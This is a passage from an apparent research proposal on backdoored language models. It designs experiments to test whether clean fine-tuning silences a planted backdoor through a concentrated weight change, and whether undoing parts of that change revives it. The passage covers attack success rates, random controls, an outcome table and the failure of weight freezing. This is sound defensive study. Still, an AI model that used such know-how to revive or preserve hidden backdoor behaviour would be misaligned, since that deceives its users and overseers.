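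An SVD splits each matrix of δ into components σ_k u_k v_kᵀ. The components with the largest σ_k may have little to do with the backdoor, since Ponkshe and colleagues found that the leading directions of an alignment update are involved in every kind of learning. It may therefore be worth ranking the components by their effect on the loss L as well as by σ_k. If G is the gradient of L with respect to the whole matrix, undoing component k changes L by about −σ_k u_kᵀGv_k.

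The experimenters would then undo larger and larger parts of δ and measure ASR on new triggered prompts at each size. The steps should be small because ASR can change abruptly. When Fu and Gao scaled down the poisoned adapter in Spark-X2.6-4B to 0.7 times its original strength, ASR was 91.7 percent. It was 25 percent at 0.5 times and zero at 0.3.

Without random controls, a positive result could easily be misread as evidence that the change is concentrated. Suppose clean tuning lowered the score on triggered prompts from 10 to −0.5, just below the threshold of 0. Undoing a random 5 percent of δ would then raise the score by about 0.5, back to the threshold. This small part would be enough because the silencing was shallow, even if the change was spread evenly over every weight.

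The random parts should match the chosen part in norm as well as in number of entries. If the entries of δ follow a bell curve, for example, a random part needs about 8 percent of the entries to match the norm of the largest 1 percent. For the low-rank test, the control would be random components of δ with the same total squared size. Random noise of equal norm, unrelated to δ, would show whether any disturbance reactivates the backdoor. Fu and Gao provide a good model for such controls. They rotated a clean adapter, which kept its size but removed its resistance to relearning.

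**Side effects.** The experimenters should also count planted outputs on prompts without a trigger, because an edit that makes the model produce the planted output everywhere has not restored a backdoor. When Fu and Gao edited only the early layers of a poisoned adapter, such false alarms rose from 8.3 to 66.7 percent. Undoing the change at the same positions in the twin would show whether the edit can create the behaviour by itself. Utility tests should cover the skills that clean tuning taught, because undoing δ moves the model back towards one without them.

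The experiments should cover all four combinations of LoRA and full fine-tuning for planting and cleaning the backdoor. Only runs that clean with full fine-tuning can show that δ is low-rank without LoRA forcing it to be. Cleaning with LoRA may also fail to silence the backdoor, and those runs would have no silencing change to test.

The possible results have quite different meanings:

| Result | What it would mean |
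|---|---|
| A small chosen part revives the backdoor, and random parts of equal norm do not | The hypothesis is true for that model |
| Small chosen and random parts both revive it | The silencing is shallow but not concentrated |
| A few ranks revive it, but a few percent of the entries do not | The change is concentrated in rank only |
| Only large parts revive it | The silencing is spread out and the hypothesis is false |
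| A few ranks revive it only after clean tuning with LoRA | The low rank probably comes from the adapter |
| The planted output also appears without the trigger, or in the twin | The edit creates the output instead of uncovering the backdoor |

A reactivation test on the same models would add a second measurement, since a backdoor silenced by a concentrated change may not be easy to relearn. It would also help to compare several remedies. He and colleagues trained one misaligned model with two closely related methods, GRPO and PEARL, then retrained the results on 18,000 examples of insecure code. The rate of misaligned replies rose to 3.2 percent after GRPO but stayed at or below 0.3 percent after the strongest version of PEARL. They did not compare the weight changes. If GRPO's change proved more concentrated, that would be the first direct evidence that concentration and fragility go together.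 Both methods used safety examples, though, so clean tuning would still need its own experiment.

Even if δ is clearly concentrated in a small set of weights, defenders could not rely on freezing those weights to keep the backdoor silenced. Freezing the weights located as safety-critical in Llama 2 did not preserve refusals, and later training could probably work around a frozen part of δ in the same way.
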